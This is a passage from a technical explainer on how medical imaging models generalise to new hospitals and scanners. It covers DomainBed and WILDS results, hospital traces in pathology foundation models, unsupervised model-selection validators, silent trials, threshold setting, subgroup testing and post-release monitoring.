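A generator can only draw on variation that it has learned or that its users know to ask for, whereas real images from many sites can contain variation that nobody expected, such as Mount Sinai's reversed X-rays. Domain generalisation means training a model for domains from which no images are available in advance. For example, a company might train a model on slides from a dozen hospitals and sell it to hundreds of others without having any images from them, even unlabelled ones.

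The number of training sites can matter more than the number of images when a model has to work at new hospitals. Suppose 10% of hospitals store images in a way that breaks any model that hasn't trained on an example. If a company picks its training hospitals at random, the chance that none of them stores images this way is 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% with five hospitals and 0.9³⁰ ≈ 4% with 30. Adding a million images from the same five hospitals would leave the chance at 59%.

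### Using several training sites

The simplest approach is to pool the images from all sites and minimise the average loss. Pooling two sources did not help on average in the glaucoma study, but two sources cover little of the possible variation.

Augmentation adds variation artificially. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes it as a way of removing features, since a network cannot rely on colour if colour changes at random during training. It helps if the random changes happen to match the differences between sites.

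Other methods try to learn features that work the same way at every site. DANN and CORAL can align the training sites with one another instead of aligning source with target. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) favours features for which the same final classifier is best at every training site. If a chest drain is strong evidence of a collapsed lung at one hospital and weak evidence at another, its best weight differs between them, so IRM discourages the network from using it. But IRM does not discourage the use of drains if they are equally informative at every training hospital, even though a new hospital may X-ray patients before inserting the drain.

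Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) gives more weight to the sites with the largest errors. In effect, it minimises

max(R₁(f), …, R_D(f))

where R₁ to R_D are the model's average losses at the D training sites. If model A is wrong on 2% of images at one site and 12% at another of equal size, and model B is wrong on 8% at both, pooling favours A and group DRO favours B. The worst training site also sets a limit for any new site whose images are a mixture of the old sites' images, because an average can't exceed its largest term. A site with an unfamiliar scanner is not such a mixture.

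### DomainBed and WILDS

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared pooling with eight special methods in DomainBed, a test suite of seven image collections. Each collection is divided into domains, such as photographs and cartoons, or different wildlife cameras. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the rest, and tried 20 random settings for each method. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. The table gives accuracy on the hidden domains for six of the methods, with settings chosen by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains.

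| Method | Main idea | Mean of seven collections | Wildlife cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Pool the domains | 67.0% | 47.2% |
| Mixup | Blend pairs of images and their labels | 67.1% | 48.9% |
| CORAL | Match feature means and covariances | 67.2% | 46.4% |
| DANN | Make domains hard to tell apart | 66.4% | 48.4% |
| IRM | Same best classifier in each domain | 66.0% | 47.9% |
| Group DRO | Weight the worst domains | 65.5% | 47.0% |

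No special method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average, however the settings were chosen. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on all four collections where the two were compared. The researchers suspect that a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning were responsible, so some earlier gains may have reflected weak baselines.

They also questioned their own datasets, because anyone who needed to classify cartoons would label a few instead of training only on photographs. They suggested hospitals and cities as more realistic domains.

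*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets with realistic shifts between training and test data. One has 455,954 patches of tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours at a hospital absent from training. Sagawa and colleagues later found that, even with colour augmentation, accuracy on these slides was about nine points lower at the new hospital than at the training hospitals.

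Koh and colleagues found that existing methods for handling distribution shifts did not close the gaps in their datasets. But they had selected datasets on which models trained in the ordinary way did much worse in new domains. They also examined shifts that caused no appreciable drop in performance, including a change of location for object recognition in BDD100K driving images. WILDS therefore shows that real shifts can seriously harm performance, but it does not show how often this happens.

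### When source accuracy predicts target accuracy

In DomainBed, ordinary training did better on new domains when it used standard techniques for improving accuracy on familiar images. This link is useful because engineers can measure accuracy on source images before they have any target images.

A simple model shows when to expect it. Suppose a classifier follows a shortcut on a share s of images and looks for disease on the rest, and that looking for disease gives the right answer with probability r. The shortcut is right 95% of the time in the source and 50% in the target.

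| Share using the shortcut, s | Accuracy on the rest, r | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 83% | 74% |
| 20% | 90% | 91% | 82% |
| 60% | 80% | 89% | 62% |

Better recognition of disease raises both the source and target scores by eight points, while heavier use of the shortcut raises the source score by six points and lowers the target score by 12. Source accuracy is therefore a good guide to target accuracy when models differ mainly in skill, but a bad one when they differ mainly in their use of shortcuts.

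For most of the collections in DomainBed, choosing settings by source accuracy worked almost as well as choosing them with labels from the hidden domain. On the wildlife cameras, however, using hidden-domain labels to choose settings raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 47.2% to 52.7%. The other large exception was a set of digits whose colour predicts the label differently in each domain. With settings chosen using hidden-domain labels, IRM reached 70.2% on these digits and ordinary training reached 58.5%. Choosing by source accuracy missed the better IRM solution, and both methods scored about 52%.

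Performance within a dataset also did not reliably predict performance across datasets in the pedestrian tests, where BGCNet missed the fewest people within a dataset but Cascade R-CNN missed the fewest across datasets.

### Hospital traces in pathology models

Developers pretrain pathology foundation models on very large collections of tissue slides, usually without labels. A hospital can then train a small classifier on their features, using relatively few labelled slides of its own. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) found that twelve such models were consistently more robust and generalised better than ordinary convolutional networks. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, and mid-sized models did as well as larger ones or better.

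A large collection can come from only a few sites. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), most leading models were trained on slides from a single institution or a few health systems.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models available by January 2025. They took 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres, and trained simple classifiers on each model's features. The classifiers identified the centre 93% to 99% of the time and the cancer type 69% to 83% of the time.

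To compare the two influences, they found the 50 patches with the most similar features to each patch, called its neighbours, and computed

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

If 30 neighbours share the cancer type and 40 share the centre, the index is 0.75. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored lowest of the models discussed, at 0.74.

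PathoROB, a later benchmark, leaves out neighbours that share both the cancer type and the centre, because they count on both sides of this ratio and so don't help show which matters more. Its index is a/(a + b), where a is the number of neighbours with the same diagnosis from another hospital and b is the number with a different diagnosis from the same hospital, both summed over all patches. A score of 1 is ideal, and 0 means that every counted neighbour comes from the same hospital and has a different diagnosis. Scores on the two versions of the index are not comparable.

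BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute whose staff helped build PathoROB, reports results for 20 models on tissue from 34 medical centres. Simple classifiers could identify the source hospital from the models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. Larger models trained on more varied data did better, as did those trained on both images and text, but none was fully robust.

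Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found a weakness in the new index. On the Camelyon collection's slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, only 10% to 46% of patches affected a model's score, because the rest had no neighbours of either informative kind. The patches that affected the score also differed between models.

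Grisi and colleagues instead search as far as necessary to find five images of each kind. If d_a is the average distance to the five nearest with the same diagnosis from another hospital, and d_b is the average distance to the five nearest with a different diagnosis from the same hospital, then

margin = (d_b − d_a) / (d_b + d_a)

Distances of 0.2 and 0.3 give a margin of 0.2. A negative margin means a patch lies closer to the wrong diagnosis from its own hospital than to the right diagnosis from another hospital. The table gives Camelyon results for five pathology models and for DINOv2-B, which was trained on everyday photographs. Accuracy is balanced accuracy.

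| Model | Tumour identified | Hospital identified | Robustness index | Median margin | Patches with margin of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.81 | 0.20 | 13% |
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.84 | 0.19 | 9% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.52 | 0.04 | 37% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.02 | −0.21 | 93% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.01 | −0.44 | 99% |
| DINOv2-B | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.56 | 0.05 | 35% |

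Hibou-L identified tumours almost as well as Virchow2, although hospital differences dominated its features. A patch can still have neighbours from its own hospital with the same diagnosis, but a classifier at a new hospital would not have those neighbours to use. DINOv2-B had a higher median margin than 11 of the 20 pathology models but was the worst at identifying tumours. A model can be less sensitive to the hospital partly because it captures less information from the slide overall.

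### Effects on diagnosis

A network's features can encode the hospital without affecting a diagnosis, so the evidence above does not by itself establish harm. De Jong and colleagues assigned each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours, then examined the patches that were misclassified. If the hospital had no influence, about 20% of the neighbours responsible for these errors would come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours did.

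A trained classifier might learn to ignore the features that identify the hospital. But De Jong and colleagues found that one they tested tended to fail on the same patches that the neighbour method had misclassified because of hospital similarity. This suggests that those features still influence the classifier, though the patches may simply be harder to classify. The task is also artificial, because each cancer type came from a different organ and a pathologist would normally know the organ.

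Grisi and colleagues tested harm more directly by training classifiers on data in which hospital and diagnosis were increasingly correlated. Models with higher median margins lost less accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.93 at hospitals seen in training and 0.64 to 0.85 at new ones, where other differences also affect accuracy. BIFOLD describes an extreme case in which a model trained this way classified a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because it came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue.

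Low sensitivity to the source does not guarantee good diagnosis. Ebbert and Della Corte used features from seven models to grade prostate cancer in patches from nine patients at one hospital. Accuracy was 72% to 80% when training and test patches came from the same slide, and 47% to 60% when the test slide was new. Virchow2, the most robust model by de Jong and colleagues' index, was one of the two least accurate on new slides. The slide was easiest to identify from HistoEncoder's features, but HistoEncoder was the most accurate on new slides.

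The drop on new slides overstates the role of shortcuts. Based on the benchmark's patch counts, always guessing a slide's most common grade would be right 55% of the time on average, while always guessing the most common grade overall would be right 46% of the time. About nine points of the 20-to-27-point drop could therefore come from no longer knowing the mix of grades on the slide. The weakest models did little better than 46% on new slides. With nine slides, the ranking of the models is uncertain.

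Scanning the same tissue on several machines separates the scanner's effect from differences between patients. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six scanners and used five foundation models to predict a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects treatment. For each specimen, they divided the standard deviation of its scores across scanners by the size of the mean score. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, averaged between 0.32 and 0.45, depending on the model.

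Those scores were logits, the logarithm of the odds. For a specimen with a mean logit of 1, a coefficient of 0.4 means the predicted probability typically ranges from about 65% to 80%. If the threshold lies in that range, the patient's result could change. Carloni and colleagues did not report how many patients' results changed, and the coefficient becomes unstable when the mean is near zero.

A January 2026 study by Thiringer and colleagues also compared scans of the same slides from different scanners. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* summarises the result as a largely stable AUROC with shifts in calibration. As with the chest X-rays at Stanford, a model can still rank patients well when its old threshold no longer works.

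*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* found more encouraging results when it tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN were fairly robust, especially when training included a few slides with varied stains.

### Training models to ignore stain and scanner

Carloni and colleagues trained a small network to bring scans of the same specimen closer together and push different specimens from the same scanner apart. This lowered the coefficient of variation for all five models, by 8% to 69%, and slightly raised the AUROC for EGFR. Training on three scanner types reduced variation across all six by 27%, and improvement levelled off with five types. Two similar scanners from one manufacturer helped less than a more varied selection, further evidence that the variety of scanners matters more than the quantity.

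SPECTRA, the method in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* from November 2026, changes the foundation model itself. It uses tissue of 46 types that researchers had prepared with 13 staining protocols and scanned on seven machines. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program picks two combinations of stain and scanner, and 900 locations in the tissue.
2. The model computes features for all 1,800 patches.
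3. For each patch, it must pick out the same location among the 900 patches from the other combination.
4. Training adjusts a small set of added weights to make the matching patches more similar and most of the others less similar.

All 900 candidates share the same stain and scanner, so the model cannot find the match by recognising these and has to use the tissue. But slides with different stains come from neighbouring slices, which contain slightly different cells, so training may also suppress some real biological differences.

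SPECTRA raised the PathoROB index for all seven models tested, by 0.05 to 0.37, and most ended near 0.9. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers also used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. On 38 other classification tasks, the average AUROC rose for every model, by 0.009 to 0.038.

Calibration got worse for four of the seven models. On one dataset from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection from many hospitals, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five points. The models may have stopped using shortcuts that worked in TCGA, or they may have lost useful information about the tissue. The study did not measure diagnostic accuracy.

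Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, had reported similar gains in July. Their fine-tuning raised the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. They also used Phikon-v2 features to group patches from five hospitals automatically, then compared the groups with the true labels, using a score that is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. Fine-tuning lowered the score for hospital from 0.46 to 0.01 and raised the score for tumour from 0.00 to 0.67. Fine-tuning had not used data from any of these five hospitals, so the improvement carried over to new ones.

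The paper's headline 43% performance gain comes from a score based on the models' rankings. The underlying results changed less; for example, the average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. The researchers work for Waiv, the company that developed the method. They had not published its details by September 2026, so others could not reproduce it.

### Models with undisclosed training data

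A test of generalisation requires images from a source the model was not trained on, which is hard to confirm when developers do not disclose their training data. Of the 20 pathology models that Grisi and colleagues tested, only one was reportedly trained on Camelyon, but some developers disclose only part of their data. Overlap between training and test data can affect rankings. Midnight-12k, which was trained only on TCGA slides, ranked first on TCGA and seventh on Camelyon. Grisi and colleagues found signs that overlap contributed to its higher rank on TCGA, though other models trained on TCGA had no similar advantage.

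General-purpose multimodal models, which take images and text, are harder to test on unseen data because they may have trained on much of the public web. Popular X-ray and driving datasets have been online for years, so a high score on one of them could reflect images or labels the model has already seen, even if the hospital or city is new to the person running the test. Private images, or images recorded after the model's training cutoff, make a better test.

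Models trained on broad data can still do poorly on specialised images, as X-ray tests showed for SAM 3 and for the multimodal model that relied on wires. Neither test measured how well a current general-purpose model performs on images from a new hospital or of pedestrians on unfamiliar streets. Scores also apply to the version tested, so those of general-purpose models from 2025 are a poor guide to the models in use at the end of 2026.

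## Choosing and checking a model at a new site

Adaptation usually leaves a hospital with many models to choose from. An engineer has to choose a method, how strongly to apply it and when to stop training, and each combination gives a different model. Nine methods, each run at three strengths and saved 50 times during training, produce 1,350 candidates for a single new scanner. The hospital could find the best one by testing them on labelled images from that scanner, but it turned to unsupervised adaptation because it had no such images.

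Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022) point out in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that in most papers on the subject, researchers avoid this problem by using target labels to choose among their candidate models. The accuracy they report is therefore what a hospital could get if it already knew which model to use.

### Ranking models without target labels

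A validator is a score that ranks candidate models for a target domain without using target labels. The simplest is accuracy on held-out source images, which works if the models that do best on source images also do best on target images. Another is the average entropy of a model's predictions on target images, which assumes that better models make more confident predictions.

Deep embedded validation (DEV) instead estimates the target loss from labelled source images, using importance weights. If W is the weight of each source image, L is its loss multiplied by that weight, and L̄ and W̄ are the averages, then

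estimated target loss = L̄ − η × (W̄ − 1), with η = Cov(L, W) / Var(W)

The weights should average 1. If they average more than 1 in a sample, it contains, by chance, too many images of the kind that is common in the target, and the second term corrects for this. For the detector that misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 30% at night, the weights are 0.53 for day and 10 for night. If 70 of 1,000 source pedestrians appear at night instead of the expected 50, the weights average 1.19 and L̄ is 22%. With η at about 0.32, the estimate drops to 16%, the true miss rate in the target city.

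Like importance weighting, DEV cannot account for images that the source lacks. It can also give extreme estimates when the weights hardly vary, because η has their variance in its denominator. Musgrave and colleagues proposed a variant, DEV-N, that rescales the weights to prevent this.

Every validator measures a property that good models tend to have but bad models can have too. Entropy, for example, gives its best score to a collapsed model that labels every patient healthy. Soft neighbourhood density, which rewards a model for placing each image's features close to those of many others, gives a high score to a model that puts all images in one cluster.

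Musgrave and colleagues compared validators on a million saved models from ten adaptation methods, using digits, office objects and different styles of picture. Source accuracy had the best average result for six of the ten methods. Their measure gave extra weight to the top of each ranking because a user keeps only the first model, so a validator that puts a useless model first is no help, even if it orders every other model correctly.

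### Eleven medical transfers

Xiong, Gallée and colleagues tested adaptation and selection together on medical images in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (August 2026). They used four collections of brain MRI scans labelled for Alzheimer's disease, four of chest X-rays labelled for pneumonia, and one of retinal images labelled for glaucoma. The retinal collection contains both scanning laser ophthalmoscopy (SLO) and optical coherence tomography (OCT) images of the same patients. From these collections they built 11 transfers, to which they applied 10 adaptation methods and 13 validators. Repeating the training with different data splits or random seeds gave more than 80,000 models.

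The best candidate for each transfer had an average balanced accuracy of 84.5%, not far below the 87.5% of models trained on labelled target images. The candidates chosen by the best validator for each transfer averaged 78.2%. Even that figure overstates what a site without labels could expect, because the best validator differed for each transfer and Xiong and colleagues needed target labels to identify it.

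The table gives balanced accuracy for each transfer. The last two columns show the two remedies they tried.

| Transfer | Best candidate | Best validator's choice | Ensemble | Choice using a few target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI: ADNI-1 to ADNI-2 | 93.2% | 85.7% | 89.0% | 87.5% |
| MRI: ADNI-1 to ADNI-3 | 94.2% | 84.5% | 88.2% | 83.3% |
| MRI: ADNI-2 to ADNI-1 | 89.2% | 82.0% | 84.2% | 83.3% |
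| MRI: ADNI-2 to ADNI-3 | 92.0% | 84.8% | 86.7% | 83.1% |
| MRI: ADNI-1 and 2 to AIBL | 93.8% | 89.0% | 89.9% | 86.0% |
| X-ray: RSNA to Child CXR | 89.7% | 79.1% | 80.0% | 85.0% |
| X-ray: Child CXR to RSNA | 78.4% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 76.9% |
| X-ray: LDD to CRD | 83.5% | 81.8% | 81.3% | 82.2% |
| X-ray: CRD to LDD | 82.9% | 74.9% | 55.1% | 80.5% |
| Retina: SLO to OCT | 65.6% | 60.1% | 63.2% | 62.6% |
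| Retina: OCT to SLO | 67.4% | 62.7% | 66.3% | 64.4% |
| Mean | 84.5% | 78.2% | 78.0% | 79.5% |

No validator was reliable throughout. On the transfer from OCT to SLO, a validator that rewards confident and varied predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 for models from one adaptation method, but it ranked models from another partly backwards (−0.42). Source loss had a correlation of 0.57 on one transfer when it ranked models from a single method, and −0.04 when it ranked the leading models from all methods. Entropy was the worst validator, and on three of the four transfers between ADNI collections it selected models with a balanced accuracy of 50.0%, no better than guessing.

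On those four transfers, the choice of model mattered more than adaptation. The best unadapted model averaged 88% and the best adapted model 92% when they were chosen using target labels. When models were chosen using DEV-N, one of the stronger validators, the averages were 81% for unadapted models and 83% for adapted ones. A hospital would have done better with an unadapted model chosen using target labels than with an adapted model chosen using DEV-N.

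Part of the gap is probably luck, because Xiong and colleagues picked the best candidate and measured its accuracy on the same images. The brain collections had only about 100 scans for this, and the highest of more than a thousand scores on so few scans will overstate that model's accuracy. But the largest gap, 10.6 points, was on a chest X-ray transfer with more images, and gaps of 6.1 to 8.3 points remained when they repeated that transfer with three other kinds of network.

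The first remedy was ensembling. They used every validator to select one model from each adaptation method, then averaged the predictions of all the selected models. The ensemble beat the best validator on every brain and retinal transfer, but it fell to 55.1% on the transfer from CRD to LDD, apparently because the predictions of bad models outweighed those of good ones. Ensembling also requires running many networks on each image.

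The second remedy was to label a few target images and keep the candidate with the highest accuracy on them. Labelling five brain scans, and 1% of the images in the other transfers, gave an average of 74.8%. Labelling 25 scans, and 5% of the images in the others, gave 79.5%. Labels helped most on the two X-ray transfers where validators had done worst.

Twenty-five scans are too few to choose among more than a thousand models. If 1,000 of the candidates are right 80% of the time, about 27 will get at least 24 of the 25 scans right by chance, and will look as good as a model that is right 96% of the time. Shortening the list before labelling any scans would reduce this problem.

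### Agreement between models

The same group also proposed a way to choose one model from the whole pool. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, build a provisional set of answers and look for the model that agrees with it best:

1. Within each adaptation method, every validator nominates one model.
2. The program averages the nominated models' predicted probabilities for each target image. The class with the highest average becomes the reference answer.
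3. Every candidate gets an agreement score. For each class, the program takes the images that the reference puts in that class and finds the share on which the candidate agrees. The score is the average of these shares.
4. The hospital keeps the candidate with the highest score.

If the reference labels 40 patients sick and 60 healthy, and a candidate gives the same label to 36 of the 40 and 48 of the 60, the candidate's score is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85.

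On seven brain and chest X-ray transfers, this method chose models with an average balanced accuracy of 84.5%. Models chosen by DEV-N, the best individual validator, averaged 81.5%, and the best candidates averaged 90.8%. The method closed almost a third of the gap between DEV-N and the best candidates. On five of the seven transfers, it beat all the individual validators.

Agreement between models is good evidence that they are right only if they don't share the same mistakes. The agreement method's reference answers are essentially those of the ensemble from the August study, so the method should fail wherever that ensemble fails. Its tests did not include the transfer from CRD to LDD. If the reference was right only 55% of the time there, a model that agreed with it perfectly would also have been right only 55% of the time.

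A hospital choosing among pretrained models has a similar problem. Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, ranked six vision-language models for detecting pneumonia at a Spanish hospital without using its labels. They sorted the target images by each model's predicted probability and split them into groups. For each group, they trained one small classifier with every image labelled healthy and another with every image labelled sick, then tested both on labelled source images. If the group is nearly all one class, one classifier will do much better than the other. A model that separates the classes well produces many such groups.

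When each model had a small classifier trained on source labels, the method ranked the six models almost correctly. Its rank correlation was 0.943 with each of the three source datasets, which means it swapped one neighbouring pair each time. Ranking by source AUROC did about as well, with correlations of 1.000, 0.943 and 0.829. The new method was clearly better when few source images were available for testing. With 50 images from Stanford's CheXpert dataset, its average correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.71 for source AUROC.

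Choosing a model was easier in this experiment than it would be in practice. One of the six models had no medical training and was predictably the worst. Larrea and colleagues also subsampled the target images so that pneumonia was as common as in the source, which a hospital without labels could not do. They say the method does not require this step, but they did not test it when prevalence differed between source and target.

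### Choosing which images to label

When comparing two models, labels are most useful on images where the models disagree. If the models agree on 95% of the images, a random sample of 100 contains only about five that can show which is better. Labelling 100 images on which they disagree gives about 20 times as much evidence for the same work.

*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) developed this idea into a method called CODA. CODA first treats the models' combined vote as the provisional answer for each image. From this it estimates how often each model confuses one class with another, and the probability that each model is the best. It then asks a person to label the image whose label should most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best, updates the estimates and repeats.

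CODA found a model within one percentage point of the best after fewer than 25 labels in more than half of 26 image or text tasks, and after fewer than 100 labels in more than 80% of them. It starts from the models' consensus, so it would probably need more labels when most of the models are wrong in the same way. It is also designed to find the most accurate model overall, which may not be the one that misses the fewest sick patients.

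### The size of a local test

The labels used to select a model should not also be used to measure how good it is. The winning model's score benefits from luck, and CODA deliberately picks images on which the models disagree, which are probably harder than average. A hospital needs a separate set of patients to test the model it has chosen.

Suppose the model finds 90 of 100 sick patients. The Wilson interval gives the range of true sensitivities that fit this result. If p is the observed share and n the number of cases, the interval is

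[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.9 and n = 100, it runs from about 83% to 94%. At the lower end, the model misses 17% of sick patients, and at the upper end 6%, so many hospitals would want a more precise answer. Halving the width takes about four times as many cases.

Sick patients are usually scarcer than healthy ones. If 5% of patients have the disease, finding 100 cases takes about 2,000 patients, and finding 400 takes about 8,000. The 1,900 healthy patients in the 2,000-patient sample are already enough to estimate specificity to within about 1.4 percentage points.

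A hospital can save work by testing a model on known cases from its archive and a sample of healthy patients. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (Awais and Rehman, 2026) recommends such enriched sets for testing before deployment, with diagnoses confirmed by experts, pathology or follow-up. But the known cases are the ones doctors found, which may be easier to detect than the ones they missed. An enriched set also inflates the share of flags that are correct, so the hospital has to recalculate that share using the real prevalence.

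Checking only the patients whom the model flags is not enough, because it shows how many flags are false alarms but not how many sick patients the model missed.

### Silent trials

Archived images may also differ from those the software will receive in daily use. In a silent trial, the model runs on new patients' images as they arrive, but doctors do not see its output. The trial can reveal failures before they affect anyone's care. A car maker can similarly run a new detector while other software or a person drives.

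*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. Its AUROC was 0.90 on held-out images from the original data. In the silent trial, with 523 kidneys from 150 patients, its AUROC was 0.50 and it flagged every kidney.

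The team suspected that the patients had changed, because the new ones were younger and the blockages were on different sides. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the new images were PNG files, while the original ones were JPEGs. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUROC to 0.84. The team then retrained the model on both sets and ran a second silent trial, in which the version that used only images reached 0.92.

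This fault could not have been found by studying archived JPEGs, and fixing it did not require an adaptation method. A hospital whose model fails should check how its software stores and prepares images before retraining the model.

Silent trials are still rare and vary widely. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) found 75 trials from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines for running them. Most reported measures such as AUROC, but far fewer described checking the model's output against what was wrong with the patients on site. A silent trial cannot show how doctors will respond to the model, because they never see its advice.

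### Setting the threshold and checking groups

A silent trial also produces local scores for setting the decision threshold. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* ran its software silently in Britain's National Health Service and used the results to decide how to configure it.

The threshold needs a safety margin. Suppose a hospital wants to catch at least 90% of sick patients and has scores for 100 of them. If it chooses the threshold that catches exactly 90, the true sensitivity is about as likely to be below 90% as above it. To be 95% confident of reaching 90%, it has to choose a threshold that catches 96 of the 100, which also causes more false alarms. This margin only covers chance, so it will not help if later patients or scanners are different.

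Kwong and colleagues aimed for a sensitivity of 90% in Toronto. In the second silent trial, the same image-only model had a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 52%, so it flagged almost half the kidneys that did not need surgery. False alarms are better than missed cases when a disease is dangerous to miss, but the threshold could have been set higher using local scores, with fewer false alarms.

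An acceptable average can hide a group for whom the model works badly. If S is the overall sensitivity and x is a group's share of the sick patients, the lowest sensitivity the group could have is

1 − (1 − S)/x

or zero if this is negative. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, applied a version of this formula to a chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84% across its studies. Women made up 47% of the patients, so their sensitivity could be as low as 66%. This would require every missed patient to be a woman, which is very unlikely, but the overall figure does not rule it out. For a group with 14% of the cases, an overall sensitivity of 86% is compatible with missing every one of them.

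Groups also need to be large enough to test. To measure a sensitivity near 90% to within five points, a hospital needs about 139 sick patients in each group. If 10% of patients have the disease, testing men and women separately requires about 2,800 patients. By this standard, Walston and colleagues judged 14 of 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis software too small.

The Toronto team reported a sensitivity of 100% for girls, with a confidence interval from 100% to 100%, but only six of the girls' kidneys in that trial needed surgery. The Wilson interval for detecting six out of six is 61% to 100%. Resampling the observed cases always gives an interval of zero width if the model got all of them right, because no resample can contain a miss.

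Hospitals should test a model separately by body part and machine, as well as by age, sex and ethnicity. A commercial fracture detector found 80% to 86% of fractures at hospitals in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands, according to AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* (2026). The hospitals differed more on wrist and hand fractures, of which it found 75% at one hospital and 91% to 94% at the others.

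### Unfamiliar images and abstention

A model that has passed these tests will still receive some images it cannot handle. Software can try to detect these images and pass them to a doctor. Low confidence is the easiest warning sign to check, but an unfamiliar image can also make a model more confident. If an unusual image doubles the value of every feature, the weighted sum in the last layer also doubles, and a predicted probability of 88% becomes 98%.

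Another approach measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images. If h holds the image's features, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the training features, the Mahalanobis distance D is given by

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

With one feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, it also accounts for which features usually rise together. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9. An image that is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on both has a distance of only about 1.5. An image that is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on one and 1.5 below on the other has a distance of 6.7, although neither value is unusual on its own.

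Engineers might set the limit so that 1% of familiar images exceed it. This should catch an X-ray of the wrong body part or one with black and white reversed. But after a change of scanner, nearly every image may exceed the limit, including those the model reads correctly. The score doesn't help with a faint tumour in an otherwise ordinary scan, because the image looks familiar. Density models can also fail by rating unfamiliar images as more likely than the training images.

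A model abstains when it returns no answer and leaves the case to a person. Suppose a model makes 110 errors on 1,000 patients, and 70 of them are among the 200 patients it is least confident about. If doctors read those 200 cases, the model makes 40 errors on the other 800, and its error rate falls from 11% to 5%. A hospital should also count how many of the 40 are missed cases, since nobody may look again at a patient the model confidently labels healthy.

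Recent tests show that many errors can remain among confident predictions. In the Hanoi chest X-rays studied by Chapagai and colleagues, 42% of the flags in the more confident half were still false alarms, and saliency maps did not help to find them. The results for the entropy validator in the August study by Xiong and colleagues were more extreme, as the candidate models with the most confident predictions were often no better than guessing. A rule to abstain when confidence is low would rarely apply to such a model.

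When a model abstains, doctors have to read the rejected cases, and patients may have to come back, as happened when Google's retinal system rejected a fifth of the photographs in Thai clinics. If most rejected images come from one clinic's old machine, that clinic's patients will be most affected.

### Monitoring after release

Scanners, patients and software change after a model goes into use. Awais and Rehman recommend watching for changes in the data, new software versions, scanner upgrades, new protocols and disagreements between the model and radiologists. Planned changes are the easiest to handle, because a hospital can repeat its local test before it relies on the model again.

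Unplanned changes are harder to see in the model's output. Suppose a clinic sees 200 patients a week, 5% of whom are sick, and the model has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. It flags about 28 patients a week, and this number typically varies by about five by chance. If the model's sensitivity falls to 50%, it will flag about 24 a week, which is within the normal variation. After 12 weeks, it will have flagged about 288 patients instead of 336, a difference large enough to stand out from chance. By then it will have missed about 48 sick patients it would have caught before.

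Monitoring the images could detect the change sooner, but it would also flag harmless changes, as the shift measures did in Guan and Zhou's pathology study.

The most direct check is to keep confirming diagnoses. In the clinic above, only about one in 170 unflagged patients is sick before the change, so labelling a random sample of them would find few misses. Awais and Rehman suggest concentrating on safety incidents, errors found in peer review, and cases where the model and the radiologist disagree. This takes less work, but it leaves out patients whom both the model and the radiologist missed. Later biopsies, emergency visits or follow-up scans can reveal some of these missed cases.

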